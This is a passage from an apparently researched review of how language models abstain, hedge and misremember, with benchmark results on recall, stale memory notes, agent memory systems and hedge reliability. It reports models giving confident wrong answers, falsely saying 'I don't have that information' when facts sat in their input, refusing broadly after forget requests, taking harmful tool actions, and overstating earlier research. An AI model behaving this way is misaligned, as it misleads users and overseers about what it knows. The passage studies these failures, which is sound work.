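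The definitions make the gap between storage and recall look larger than it would on a single question. A fact counts as stored after one success, but one failure out of four is enough for it to count as not known. A model that always names the bassist from the band but can't name the band from the bassist is therefore counted as failing to recall the fact. But GPT-5 failed to recall about 17% of its stored facts even on the forward questions alone, so the definitions don't explain the whole gap. The storage figures could also be somewhat too high, because a long passage may help a model guess. Calderon and colleagues tried to choose answers that the passage didn't give away, but they relied on a language model to choose them.

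### Is "I cannot recall" literally true?

In ordinary English, "I cannot recall" suggests that the speaker once had the fact, while "I have no information about that" suggests that they never did. When a strong model fails on a fact from Wikipedia, "I cannot recall" is usually the more accurate description. Recall failures made up more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors in Calderon and colleagues' study, and the share was larger in stronger models. The same may not be true of specialist or local facts that appear in few training documents.

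However, a model may use a phrase such as "I cannot recall" for reasons other than its accuracy. Calderon and colleagues told the models to reply with only an answer. Fewer than 5% of the replies were partly right, impossible to verify or without an answer, so when recall failed, the models nearly always gave a wrong answer. The instruction discouraged abstention, so the models might abstain more in ordinary conversation. The study also can't show whether they would use different words for a fact they had stored and one they had not.

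"Cannot" is often too strong as well. A model that fails on one question may produce the same fact when the question is reversed, or pick it from a list. Someone who gets "I cannot recall" from a strong model could reasonably ask about the fact in another way.

Invented terms offer a cleaner test of missing memory, because no model can have stored their meanings. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on terms and entities that don't exist. Its six main models made something up 33.4% of the time when asked what a term meant, but were wrong only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. So the models could often tell that a term was unfamiliar, but answered anyway if the question implied that it was real.

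The rate ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. These are small or fairly old models, and newer ones may do better. A low rate doesn't prove that a model recognises gaps in its memory, because the models that abstained most on invented terms also tended to abstain more on real ones.

### How often do models abstain on factual benchmarks?

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, introduced AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its index subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. Abstaining counts as zero, so it raises a model's expected score whenever the model is more likely to be wrong than right.

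The number of wrong answers follows from the two published scores. Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 67% and an index of 43. It must have answered about 67 − 43 = 24% of the questions wrongly. On the remaining 9% it abstained or gave a partly right answer. The same subtraction works for other models:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Wrong answers as a share of failures |
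|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 24% | 15% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 4% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% |

The last column shows what Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. This is the percentage of a model's responses that were wrong answers, counting only the questions it failed to answer correctly. These estimates could be off by about three points because the published scores are rounded.

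Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the leaderboard, but when it didn't know an answer, it gave a wrong one almost three times out of four. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest index, at 44. Claude models held the top three places for accuracy, and the lowest of them scored 65%. Astra's accuracy was therefore at most 65%, which means it answered at most about 21% of the questions wrongly. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy when Artificial Analysis tested it, but it abstained so rarely that its index was only 20.

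Models with about the same knowledge can abstain at very different rates. Artificial Analysis found nearly equal accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave little more than half as many wrong answers. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found a similar contrast between two older models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which each described 38.8% of the people, places and other entities correctly. Llama made things up in 30.0% of its replies and Gemma in 58.7%, so Llama must have abstained on about 31% and Gemma on less than 3%.

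Abstaining more has a drawback. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined almost half of the questions in KGHaluBench, presumably including some they could have answered. On AA-Omniscience, the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Like selective risk, this rate is not very informative on its own. In the edition where Artificial Analysis reported this result, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 ranked at the top of the index.

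Generally stronger models don't always abstain more sensibly either. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the benchmark, found that MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on tests of general ability but had high hallucination rates. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of the first 40 models scored above zero, and the best scored 13. The leading scores have risen a lot since then. Accuracy rose too, so part of that rise comes from models knowing more. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models now score lower, so figures from the new version aren't comparable with those in the table.

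Some benchmarks report a single number that hides the split between abstentions and errors. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) has 1,000 short questions on facts from subjects such as history, science and sport. It publishes accuracy and the share of questions attempted, but ranks models by F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted ones. If c is the share correct and a the share attempted, this simplifies to

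F1 = 2c / (1 + a).

*Thomson* (2026), a report on continued training of frontier models, uses F1 for this benchmark, but a reader would also need the share of questions attempted to work out how often a model was wrong. For example, a model that attempts all 1,000 questions and gets 667 right has an F1 of 0.67, as does a model that attempts only 500 and gets them all right. The first has given 333 wrong answers and the second none.

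These benchmarks usually can't show whether a model had stored the fact it missed. Models with access to search tools scored almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified, which at least suggests that the questions are sound. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses questions whose answers all appear in Wikipedia. Strong models seem to have stored much of Wikipedia, so many of their failures on these questions are probably failures of recall.

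### A wrong note is worse than an empty one

With supplied memory, researchers can control exactly what is missing. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) used shopping problems such as 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, which total $46. In a first session, the model was told that the pens came to $27, so it arrived at $55. A second session began with only a short note from the first. The user said the pens subtotal was wrong and asked the model to recheck it.

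Kwon varied what the note contained. When the note held only "the total is $55", the model had no prices or quantities to recalculate from, so the only sound reply was to say that it couldn't work out the total. With an empty note, the model couldn't calculate the total either, but it had no wrong total to repeat.

With the empty note, Llama 3.1 8B and Grok 4.3 abstained in all 96 of their runs. With the note that kept the wrong total, neither model gave the right answer in any run. Llama gave a wrong value in 17% of runs and Grok in 57%. All of Grok's wrong values repeated the old total exactly, as did more than half of Llama's.

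As Kwon points out, a model with an empty note can do little except abstain, because it has no numbers to work with. The more informative result is that one stale number turned some of those abstentions into errors, even though the user had just said that part of the calculation was wrong.

Kwon repeated the test with six more models. Four of the eight gave wrong values more often with the stale note than with the empty one. The increase was 83 percentage points for DeepSeek's chat model, 57 for Grok, 39 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 17 for Llama. The other four, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, abstained with both notes. GPT-4o mini is a small model, so size doesn't seem to explain the difference. All four models that abstained come from OpenAI or Anthropic, and none of the others do, which suggests that training plays a part, though eight models are too few to be sure.

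The division isn't completely stable either. In a separate check, GPT-4o mini gave wrong values 29% of the time with the usual randomness in its word choice and never without it. The planted mistake also makes the test harder than many real cases. When the note contained a mistake the model had made itself, the effect was in the same direction but smaller.

Kwon describes these errors as confident, but the scoring used only the value on the final answer line and ignored any hedges elsewhere in the reply. In a related test on recorded dialogues, Claude Opus warned that a time was "unverified" but still put the wrong time on half of its answer lines. A person might notice the warning in such a hedged answer, but a program that reads only the answer line would miss it.

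In this test, Llama and Grok recovered the right answer in 99–100% of runs when the note held the original prices and quantities instead of the total. Adding neutral filler to the stale note to make it at least as long didn't help at all. Keeping the original figures requires the source to fit in the note, which is easy for a shopping list but may be impossible for a long conversation.

### When the reply has to contain an answer

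Software often asks a model to fill in a form instead of writing free text. Kwon therefore repeated the test with two kinds of form. One had an answer field in which the model could write "INSUFFICIENT". The other had a field that required a number. The table gives the share of runs with the stale note in which the model gave a wrong value. For the required number, it counts only exact copies of the old total:

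| Model | Free text | Form that allows "INSUFFICIENT" | Form that requires a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 48% | 49% |
| Grok 4.3 | 57% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 85% |

The four models that had always abstained in free text now repeated the old total most or all of the time. Forcing a model to give a number from an empty note also produced wrong answers, but none matched the old total. Sonnet still abstained on half of the problems when the note was empty and the form required a number, but it never abstained with the stale note.

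These results show that abstention measured in one format may not carry over to another. They also suggest a simple precaution: letting every answer field accept "insufficient information". That option eliminated Grok's errors, but Llama gave wrong values more often with it than in free text, so its effect has to be tested for each model.

Kwon found a similar pattern on τ-bench, a benchmark for AI agents that act through software tools. When the models had a tool for passing the case to someone else, the strongest ones used it and took a harmful action in at most 7% of cases. Open models and GPT-4o mini took one in 78–96%. Without that tool, three of the four strongest models also took harmful actions, while Claude Opus 4.8 still refused.

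### Two ways to count an agent's errors

Kwon's notes were short and artificial. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) tested memory systems for AI agents on longer histories. A program generated facts about fictional users before a language model wrote chats and emails containing them, so the right answers were known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the questions from what each memory system supplied, and a second model judged the answers.

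Four of the systems matter here. The vector store retrieves the records whose embeddings are most similar to the question. The curated summary is a text of limited length that a model updates, dropping older material when the text runs out of room. The graph stores facts as links between people and things, and records who reported each fact. The layered system combines a graph with a summary and retrieves extra records for each question.

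Six users had histories of nine weeks, and each system gave 972 answers about them:

| System | Correct | Specific wrong claim | Abstention judged wrong | Specific claims as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered | 86.4% | 12.8% | 0.8% | 93.9% |
| Graph | 81.8% | 15.2% | 3.0% | 83.6% |
| Curated summary | 79.7% | 14.6% | 5.7% | 72.1% |
| Vector store | 72.9% | 17.0% | 10.1% | 62.7% |

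The layered system was right more often than the vector store, but it gave less warning when it failed. It abstained on only 8 of the 132 questions it got wrong, while the vector store abstained on 98 of 263. The layered system still made the fewest false claims, 124 compared with the vector store's 165.

The share of all answers that are false claims is the first figure to check when choosing a system, because it measures how much misinformation users will receive. The share of errors that are false claims is more useful for deciding how to handle errors. If nearly all errors look like normal answers, waiting for the system to say "I don't know" will catch almost none of them.

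The second figure, the share of errors that were false claims, can mislead on its own. If the vector store had correctly answered all 98 questions on which it wrongly abstained, its users would have received the same 165 false claims and 98 more correct answers, yet this share would have risen from 62.7% to 100%. The hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience has the same weakness because it also leaves correct answers out of the denominator.

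The difference in false claims is also less certain than the difference in abstention. Spencer had DeepSeek V3.2 judge all the answers again, and it was much stricter. By its judgments, the two systems made specific wrong claims in nearly the same share of answers, 23.6% for the layered system and 23.9% for the vector store. But specific claims still made up 85.4% of the layered system's errors and only 62.5% of the vector store's.

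To separate abstentions from specific claims, Spencer used phrase matching on the answers that had been judged wrong. An answer counted as an abstention if it contained any of these phrases, in capitals or not:

- "don't have" or "don't know";
- "no information", "no record", "no mention" or "no notes";
- "not in my notes" or "not in the notes";
- "no such";
- "unable to".

All other wrong answers counted as specific wrong claims. Spencer had not checked the rule against human labels. The rule would count a bare "I cannot recall" or an uncontracted "I do not know" as a specific wrong claim, because neither matches any of its phrases. It would also count hedged answers such as "I don't know the exact day, but I think it was Tuesday" as abstentions.

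All four systems used the same model to write answers, so these mistakes probably affected all of them to some extent. They are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 93.9% against 62.7%. But the rule doesn't look for hedges such as "I think", so the 93.9% may include errors stated with some doubt.

The count of 8 abstentions also leaves out correct ones, because Spencer applied the rule only to wrong answers. Some test questions had no answer in the user's history, and the layered system may have correctly abstained on many of these.

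Most of the failures that Spencer traced began when the systems wrote their memories. On a separate set of shorter histories, an audit checked whether each stored memory contained the facts needed to answer the questions. When a fact was absent or distorted, the system got the question wrong 24.2% of the time, compared with 1.6% when the fact was stored cleanly. Absent or distorted facts accounted for 79% of the wrong answers. The same model did the audit and judged the answers, which could exaggerate the link. Still, the result contrasts sharply with that for the Wikipedia facts, which strong models had nearly always stored but often couldn't recall.

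### "I don't have that information", when the model does

Models can also abstain when they have been given the correct answer. In one of Kwon's tests with the stale note, the user told the model the correct total. Claude Opus accepted it in only 22% of runs and abstained in the rest, while Llama and Sonnet always accepted it.

A larger example is the benchmark in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which contains 50 long synthetic conversations in which users ask an assistant to delete certain facts. In one, the user asks it to forget a plan to study critical care nursing and a habit of cycling on a particular trail. The assistant should then treat those facts as gone but still be able to state the user's weekly work schedule.

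Each conversation has three questions about facts that nobody asked the system to delete, for a total of 150 questions. Each conversation also has a control version, in which small talk replaces the requests to forget. A system gets credit for preserving a fact only if it answers correctly in both versions.

In one setup, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had no separate memory system and received the whole conversation in its input. It earned credit on 46% of the 150 questions. In 66 of the 81 failures, it replied with a blanket "I don't have that information," which was false because the facts were still in its input.

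Xie and colleagues suggest that the model had turned a request to forget a few facts into a general refusal to answer. This is plausible, but the requests may not account for all 66 refusals. A question also counts as failed if the model misses it in the control version, where it answered only 75% of similar questions correctly. GPT-5.6 Luna, given the same conversations in full, preserved 73.3%, so the problem depends heavily on the model.

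When users had asked the model to forget a fact, the benchmark gave it credit for answers such as "I don't have that information." Those answers were also false, because the facts were still in the input. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash earned credit for forgetting on 53.6% of direct questions, but on only 32.9% of questions that tried to extract the facts by other means, such as telling it to disregard earlier requests to forget.

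In other systems, the reply "I don't have that information" could be true. When it ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, LangMem, a memory system that can delete its own notes, removed facts that nobody had asked it to forget, including a user's street address. It preserved only 20% of the untargeted facts, although it also struggled in the control version. If it then replied that it didn't have the address, it would be right. A user who sees only such a reply can't tell whether the assistant has lost the fact or is refusing to use it.

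## Do unprompted hedges fall on the wrong answers?

A model that answers a question may still hedge without being asked to. In the most careful test so far, Sadi and colleagues found hedges in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Hedged answers were therefore more likely to be wrong, but about three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. Two other studies found a weaker link or none. Hedges were a much better sign that a question had no answer.

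### A preregistered test

Sadi and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before they scored any replies. One hypothesis was that a model still sounds confident when it is wrong. They tested five open-weight models: Nemotron 3 Super, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Of the 142 factual questions, 78 were on general knowledge, mostly trivia. The other 64 came from medical and legal exams and from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions.

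Each model received every question in two forms, one complete and one without the key name or description. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The instructions were to answer accurately and concisely, with no mention of uncertainty, so any hedge was unprompted. The instruction to be concise may have discouraged some hedges.

Two of the researchers coded the wording of each reply as "hedged", "qualified" or "assertive". Hedged replies used phrases such as "I think" and "might", while assertive replies used words such as "definitely". The middle level, "qualified", included both plain statements and replies with words such as "likely" and "generally".

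Without the abstentions, 1,169 answers remained. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Wrong | Right | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 200 | 64.0% |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 969 | 40.2% |
| Total | 518 | 651 | 1,169 | 44.3% |

Hedge precision was therefore 64.0%, and hedge recall was 24.7%. Recall ranged from 17.5% for Nemotron 3 Super to 39.2% for Gemma 4 31B. Sadi and colleagues don't report how often each model hedged when it was right, so Gemma 4 may hedge more often overall.

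Removing the key name from the questions should have made the models less sure. They hedged more often, on about 22% of answers instead of 14%, but much of the increase was on right answers. The share of right answers with a hedge doubled from 8.2% to 16.4%. The share of wrong answers with a hedge rose from 22.3% to 27.3%, an increase small enough to be due to chance. When a model answered an incomplete question without a hedge, it was wrong nearly half the time.

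The models also rarely told the user what they had assumed. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions named the missing person or thing, or mentioned that something was missing. Opening with "If you mean Geronimo" would be more useful than opening with "I think", because the user could see whether the model had guessed the right person.

### Why a clear association is still a weak signal

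Answers with a hedge were wrong 128 times and right 72 times, while answers without one were wrong 390 times and right 579 times, which gives an odds ratio for error of about 2.6. Sadi and colleagues also ran a regression that allows for some questions and models attracting more hedges than others. It gave an odds ratio of 2.45 (95% confidence interval 1.53 to 3.93), so the link is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the AUROC of the three-level code was only 0.56.

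The two figures are compatible because most answers have no hedge, whether right or wrong, as in the earlier example with 1,000 answers. Here, about 67% of pairs of one wrong and one right answer contain no hedge.

More frequent hedging wouldn't help much if the odds ratio stayed the same. For a yes-or-no signal with an odds ratio of R, the highest possible AUROC is

√R / (1 + √R),

which the signal reaches only if it appears on that share of wrong answers and is absent from the same share of right ones. For an R of 2.45, the limit is 0.61. An AUROC of 0.95, the level at which Yona and colleagues found that filtering cost few correct answers, would take an odds ratio of 361. An odds ratio of 2.45 would be a substantial finding for a risk factor in medicine, but it is far too small to sort individual answers.

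A significance test can mislead in the same way. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) studied models that classified classroom talk and explained their choices. Words such as "might" and "could" were more common in explanations of wrong choices (p < 0.001). With enough explanations, even a small difference can produce a p-value that low.

The rest of an answer may be a better guide to whether it is right than its hedges are. *Pinocchio* (2026) introduces a program that estimates whether another model's answer is right. It ranked right answers above wrong answers to the same question with an AUROC of 0.726. Inserting or deleting phrases such as "maybe" and "I think" barely changed its overall performance.

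### How the labels affect the result

The audit that reclassified 247 replies as abstentions matters even more for hedges than for error rates. Some of those replies contained a hedge, such as "I'm not sure which team you're referring to". If all 247 had stayed in the data as hedged wrong answers, hedge recall would have been 49% instead of 25%, hedge precision 84% instead of 64%, and AUROC about 0.69. The real effect would have been smaller, because raters had marked a few of these replies as right and some may not have contained a hedge. Even so, the original labels could have made hedges look like a fairly good warning of error.

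The two raters agreed poorly on the hedging labels at first, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.498 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). They reread the definitions and scored the column again, as their registered plan allowed, and then agreed on all 359 replies that both had scored. This shows that they were now applying the same rule but, as with correctness, not that the rule was right. The rule put "likely" at the middle level, so some of the 390 errors labeled unhedged probably did express mild doubt.

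Another difficulty is that 14 of the exam questions referred to answer options that the models never saw ("Which of the following..."). The models answered even the complete versions of these questions wrongly 92% of the time, and those answers make up about a fifth of all wrong answers to complete questions. Sadi and colleagues recalculated the error rates without these questions but didn't report the same check for hedges.

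The study also turned reasoning off or set it to its lowest level. Models that reason first might hedge their answers differently. Some evidence suggests that hedges in the reasoning are informative. In *SELFDOUBT* (2026), six of seven models were right at least 90% of the time when their reasoning contained no hedges.

### No link in answers about MRI scanners

Radau (2026), in *MRI-Eval*, found no link between hedges and errors. The benchmark has 1,365 multiple-choice items on MRI physics and the operation of GE scanners. For the hedging analysis, Radau removed the answer options and had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B reply in free text. A fifth model, Grok, marked the 5,460 replies as correct or incorrect. The AUROC of hedging as a predictor of errors was about 0.50, which is chance level, for every model.

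This is surprising because the models' accuracy varied widely by topic. The three commercial models got 93–96% of the questions on relaxation times and image contrast right, but only 26–30% of those on operating GE scanners. If they had hedged noticeably more on the scanner questions, and the analysis had detected it, AUROC should have been above 0.5. Some of their wrong answers were also plausible. For example, when asked about a GE technique called ARC, Sonnet named GRAPPA, a better-known term from outside GE's vocabulary.

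However, Radau doesn't explain how the analysis detected hedges or how many it found, and gives only "maybe" and "possibly" as examples. An AUROC near 0.50 could mean that the models hedged right and wrong answers equally often, or that they hardly hedged at all. If 2% of wrong answers and 1% of right ones carried a hedge, the odds ratio would be about 2, but AUROC would be only 0.505. A detector that missed most of the hedges would also push AUROC toward 0.50.

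Grok's marking errors could have hidden part of a link between hedges and wrong answers, but probably not all of it. A human checked 136 of Sonnet's replies and agreed with Grok on 122. In 13 of the other 14 cases, Grok had rejected an answer that the human accepted. If Grok made this mistake at the same rate throughout, the errors would lower a true AUROC of 0.57 to roughly 0.55.

Radau changed the prompts for questions about GE equipment to tell the models which scanner to assume. The models had declined 1.7% of these questions because the scanner was unspecified, and the change cut this to 0.07%. Radau calls these replies "hedge responses", but they are abstentions by the definition used here. They were too rare to affect the result much.

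### Wrong answers and unanswerable questions

An older study appears at first to contradict these results. In *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) used a fixed word list to count the hedge words in replies from Llama 2, a family of models from 2023. They didn't ask the models to express uncertainty. Replies contained an average of 1.67 hedge words for answerable questions and 4.79 for unanswerable ones, such as what colour iPhone Einstein preferred.

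The hedge count separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.75 in models trained on human feedback and 0.69 in models without that training. With a suitable threshold, it flagged about half of the unanswerable questions and 10% of the answerable ones.

Tomani and colleagues also tested whether the count of hedge words could separate right answers from wrong ones. Across five sets of answerable questions, the average AUROC for the models trained on human feedback was 0.53. On TriviaQA, which also supplied 59 of the questions in Sadi and colleagues' study, it was 0.51. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, it was 0.43, so right answers tended to contain more hedge words than wrong ones. The grading may explain this, because a reply counted as right if it contained the reference answer anywhere, and a long reply is more likely to contain both the answer and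 a hedge.

The studies therefore agree quite well once the two tasks are separated:

| Study | What the hedges had to separate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sadi and colleagues | right and wrong answers | 0.56 |
| Radau | right and wrong answers | about 0.50 |
| Tomani and colleagues | right and wrong answers | 0.53 |
| Tomani and colleagues | answerable and unanswerable questions | 0.75 |
| Tomani and colleagues | wrong answers and replies to unanswerable questions | 0.72 |

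The last row gives the most direct comparison. Wrong answers to answerable questions contained 1.92 hedge words on average, only slightly more than the 1.67 for all answers to answerable questions. The models used many more hedges when a question had no answer.

Tomani and colleagues found the opposite pattern with semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies when a model answers the same question several times. Its average AUROC was 0.69 for errors and 0.60 for unanswerable questions. The variation between answers thus contained information about errors that the models' hedges did not.

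A likely reason is that the wording of an unanswerable question often shows that it has no answer. For example, a question about Einstein's iPhone has no answer because he died long before the iPhone existed. People who write about such questions usually express doubt. A question about an obscure bassist looks much like one about a famous bassist, so the wording gives a model less reason to hedge.

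The gap in hedge words may also overstate how much more doubt the models expressed. Tomani and colleagues didn't divide the count by the length of the reply, and unanswerable questions may get longer replies. Some of those replies were probably abstentions that explained why nobody could know the answer, not hedged answers.

Results for one kind of unanswerable question may not apply to another. The set that Tomani and colleagues used comes from *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* and includes many questions that nobody can answer. Other questions have an answer but lack a detail needed to find it, as when a user asks "Of which tribe was this chief?" without naming the chief. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect each kind. Probes for missing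 information carried over well from one set of maths problems to another, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.97, while probes for questions without a known answer did poorly on maths problems. This difference shrank when they controlled for wording, so they left open whether models represent the two kinds separately.

*VisionTrap* (2025) reports that models used few hedges when they explained their answers to unanswerable questions about images. The explanations contained "likely" 123 times and "is" 2,033 times. But "is" outnumbers "likely" in almost any English text, so this comparison is weak evidence that the models were overconfident.

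### What happens when abstentions count?

The data from Sadi and colleagues show a similar contrast when abstentions are included. The models abstained far more often on the incomplete questions, usually by asking what the user meant. About 48% of replies to incomplete questions were abstentions or contained a hedge, compared with 15% of replies to complete questions. Treating either as a sign of doubt would identify incomplete questions with an AUROC of about 0.67. Hedges alone, among the questions the models answered, give an AUROC of only 0.54.

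Leaving out abstentions can also make expressed doubt look less useful for finding errors, because a model that declines the questions it is least sure of has fewer doubtful answers left to hedge. The study had 251 abstentions. If we assume the models would have got all of those questions wrong, hedges and abstentions together have an AUROC of about 0.69 for errors. If we assume they would have got 52% wrong, as they did on the incomplete questions they answered, the AUROC is 0.57.

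But this can't explain the weak result on ordinary questions. The models abstained on only 12 of the 710 complete prompts, and the AUROC of hedges on the rest was still about 0.57.

All three studies of errors relied mostly on short questions with a single answer. In a longer reply, a model might hedge only the one doubtful claim among ten reliable ones, and a single label for the whole reply would not show that. The studies also covered only a few models, and none tested the latest commercial ones, such as GPT-6 Astra.

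### Hedges that don't express doubt

People often hedge when they have no doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example "You might have misunderstood this paragraph", which can be a polite way of telling someone that they did misunderstand it. Hedging can also protect a speaker's reputation, because a firm claim attracts more criticism if it proves wrong. Language models learn from text that contains many such hedges.

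Some evaluations reward models for polite hedging. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) scores how open a reply is to other views, and gives up to four points for phrases such as "I think" and "I'm not fully sure" because they make the other person less inclined to argue. This is reasonable when discussing opinions, but if a model uses the same phrases in factual answers, they will also appear on answers it is sure of, and hedge precision will fall. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) points out that existing research doesn't separate performed hesitancy from real doubt. A phrase list can't separate them either, because both use the same words.

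Cautious wording can depend on who seems to be asking. Sadi and colleagues also asked their models 50 harmless safety questions, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia. The replies included a safety warning 91% of the time when the user gave no identity, and 99% when the user claimed to be a patient with a new prescription. The rate rose even though some questions, such as those about ladders or grease fires, had nothing to do with prescriptions. The example shows that a model can become more cautious when the facts haven't changed, although safety warnings aren't hedges.

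The most detailed evidence comes from *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026), which tests how models reply when a researcher asks whether anyone has already studied a question. The main test used 40 questions from papers newly accepted at a machine-learning conference. The papers had appeared after the models were trained, and the models' search tools couldn't retrieve them, so the right answer was that the question was still open.

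Each model gave an ordinary answer. In a separate session with the same search results, it also gave a yes-or-no judgment and a probability that someone had already studied the question. Two other language models then labelled each ordinary answer as "studied", "open" or "hedged". An answer counted as hedged if it:

- called the question partly studied;
- called it open but described earlier papers as having done most of the work;
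- left the matter unclear in some other way.

This label applies to the whole answer, so an answer could count as hedged without containing "may" or "possibly". The results therefore aren't comparable with the hedge rates in the other studies.

GPT-6 Astra judged 98% of the questions to be open, but only 8% of its ordinary answers stated this plainly. The gap for the other five systems, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, ranged from 30 to 62 percentage points. For example, GPT-6 Sol wrote to a user that earlier work had answered a question "substantially, though your exact setting may still be open". Separately, it judged the same question unstudied and put the chance of an earlier study at 30%.

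That 30% is real doubt, so some hedging was justified. But Zyskind also found the mismatch where the models reported little doubt. In a second test, on questions built from published papers or about invented entities, the models gave a probability of 10% or less in 210 cases, yet in 127 of these the ordinary answer suggested that earlier work had answered some or all of the question. By contrast, when a question had been studied and the models had the paper that answered it, they said so clearly in 88–100% of answers.

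The models hedged much more often when they were given a closely related paper. Zyskind gave them four papers with each open question, then replaced the closest one with a paper that only shared the topic. The share of hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%, although the models judged nearly all the questions to be open in both conditions. Mentioning closely related work is useful to a researcher, but the models often overstated how close it was. On the conference questions, they claimed 43 times that a paper nearly or fully answered the question, and a separate check rejected 34 of those claims.

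Language models supplied both the labels and the checks. The two labellers agreed on 87% of all answers, but on only 78% of answers to the conference questions when the models had been given a fixed list of papers. Labelling mistakes at that rate would change the exact percentages but are unlikely to explain a gap as large as Astra's.

More capable models did not give plainer answers. Across 22 models that received the same papers, general capability correlated at 0.65 with the accuracy of the separate judgments, but also at 0.81 with the size of the gap between those judgments and the ordinary answers. Zyskind closed most of the gap with a template that stated the model's judgment first and then described what the closest paper had left unanswered. This raised Astra's share of plain answers from 8% to 95%. However, the template repeats any mistake in the judgment. Given a fixed list of papers,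 Claude Opus 5.5 judged only 85% of the questions to be open, so its rebuilt answers to the rest were wrong and contained no hedge.

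## Does a given hedge stand for the same confidence each time?

If a model writes "I think" only when it has about a 60% chance of being right, a reader could learn that rate and use it, even if most people would take "I think" to mean a different level of confidence. Several studies have tested whether models are this consistent by prompting them to hedge and then measuring how often answers with each phrase were correct. Broad groups of more confident phrases usually went with higher accuracy, but the accuracy for any single phrase varied a lot across models and tasks.

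### How often is "I believe" right?

Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, built a system for questions where the retrieved notes may be wrong. It first reports what the notes contain and then gives the model's own answer. In one test, the notes wrongly listed the Alabama Hall of Fame as John Steinbeck's award. The system repeated this error and then added that, "as far as I know", he received the Nobel Prize in Literature.

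"As far as I know" belongs to the format of the reply, so it can't help a reader tell good answers from bad ones. Pham Van and Tran therefore sorted the second part of each reply by the other words of certainty or doubt in it:

| Wording | Qwen3.5 35B: answers | Right | Llama 3.1 8B: answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
| no such word | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |
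| "I believe", "likely" | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "not sure", "possibly" | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |

The order is right for both models. But Qwen used none of these words in 67% of its answers, and those answers were right 21 percentage points less often than the ones it marked as confident, so the absence of a hedge didn't mean high confidence.

Of Qwen's 219 answers with a hedge, 141 were wrong, a hedge precision of 64%. Sadi and colleagues found the same precision for unprompted hedges. Only 14% of Qwen's wrong answers contained a hedge (its hedge recall). Llama hedged far more often, with a precision of 56% and a recall of 41%.

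Using only whether Qwen hedged to predict errors gives an AUROC of 0.55. Using all four levels in the table raises it to 0.62. So for this model, "I am confident" was more useful for finding errors than the hedges were, because answers without it were less likely to be right.

With about 100 answers in each group, the 13-point gap between Qwen's two kinds of hedge could be anywhere from about 1 to 26 points. The true range is probably wider, since each question appeared up to four times with different notes.

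The hedges also came only partly from the model. The model first made six lists of relevant claims, and a small trained network estimated how likely each claim was to be true, partly from how many lists contained it. For example, the correct claim that Niko Tinbergen was Richard Dawkins's doctoral adviser appeared in all six lists, while a false claim about Tinbergen's own adviser appeared in one. The system then attached a hedge to each claim to match its estimated likelihood before the model wrote its answer. The result shows that a model can pass on the confidence expressed in hedges it is given, but not that it would choose the same hedges on its own.

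By design, the system also used more confident wording for facts that bore directly on the question. Its formula presents a relevant fact with a 50% chance of being true as though the chance were 67%. A side fact needs an 89% chance to get the same wording. This may help the model use the right facts, but the same phrase can then stand for two different probabilities.

### Giving the model its own dictionary

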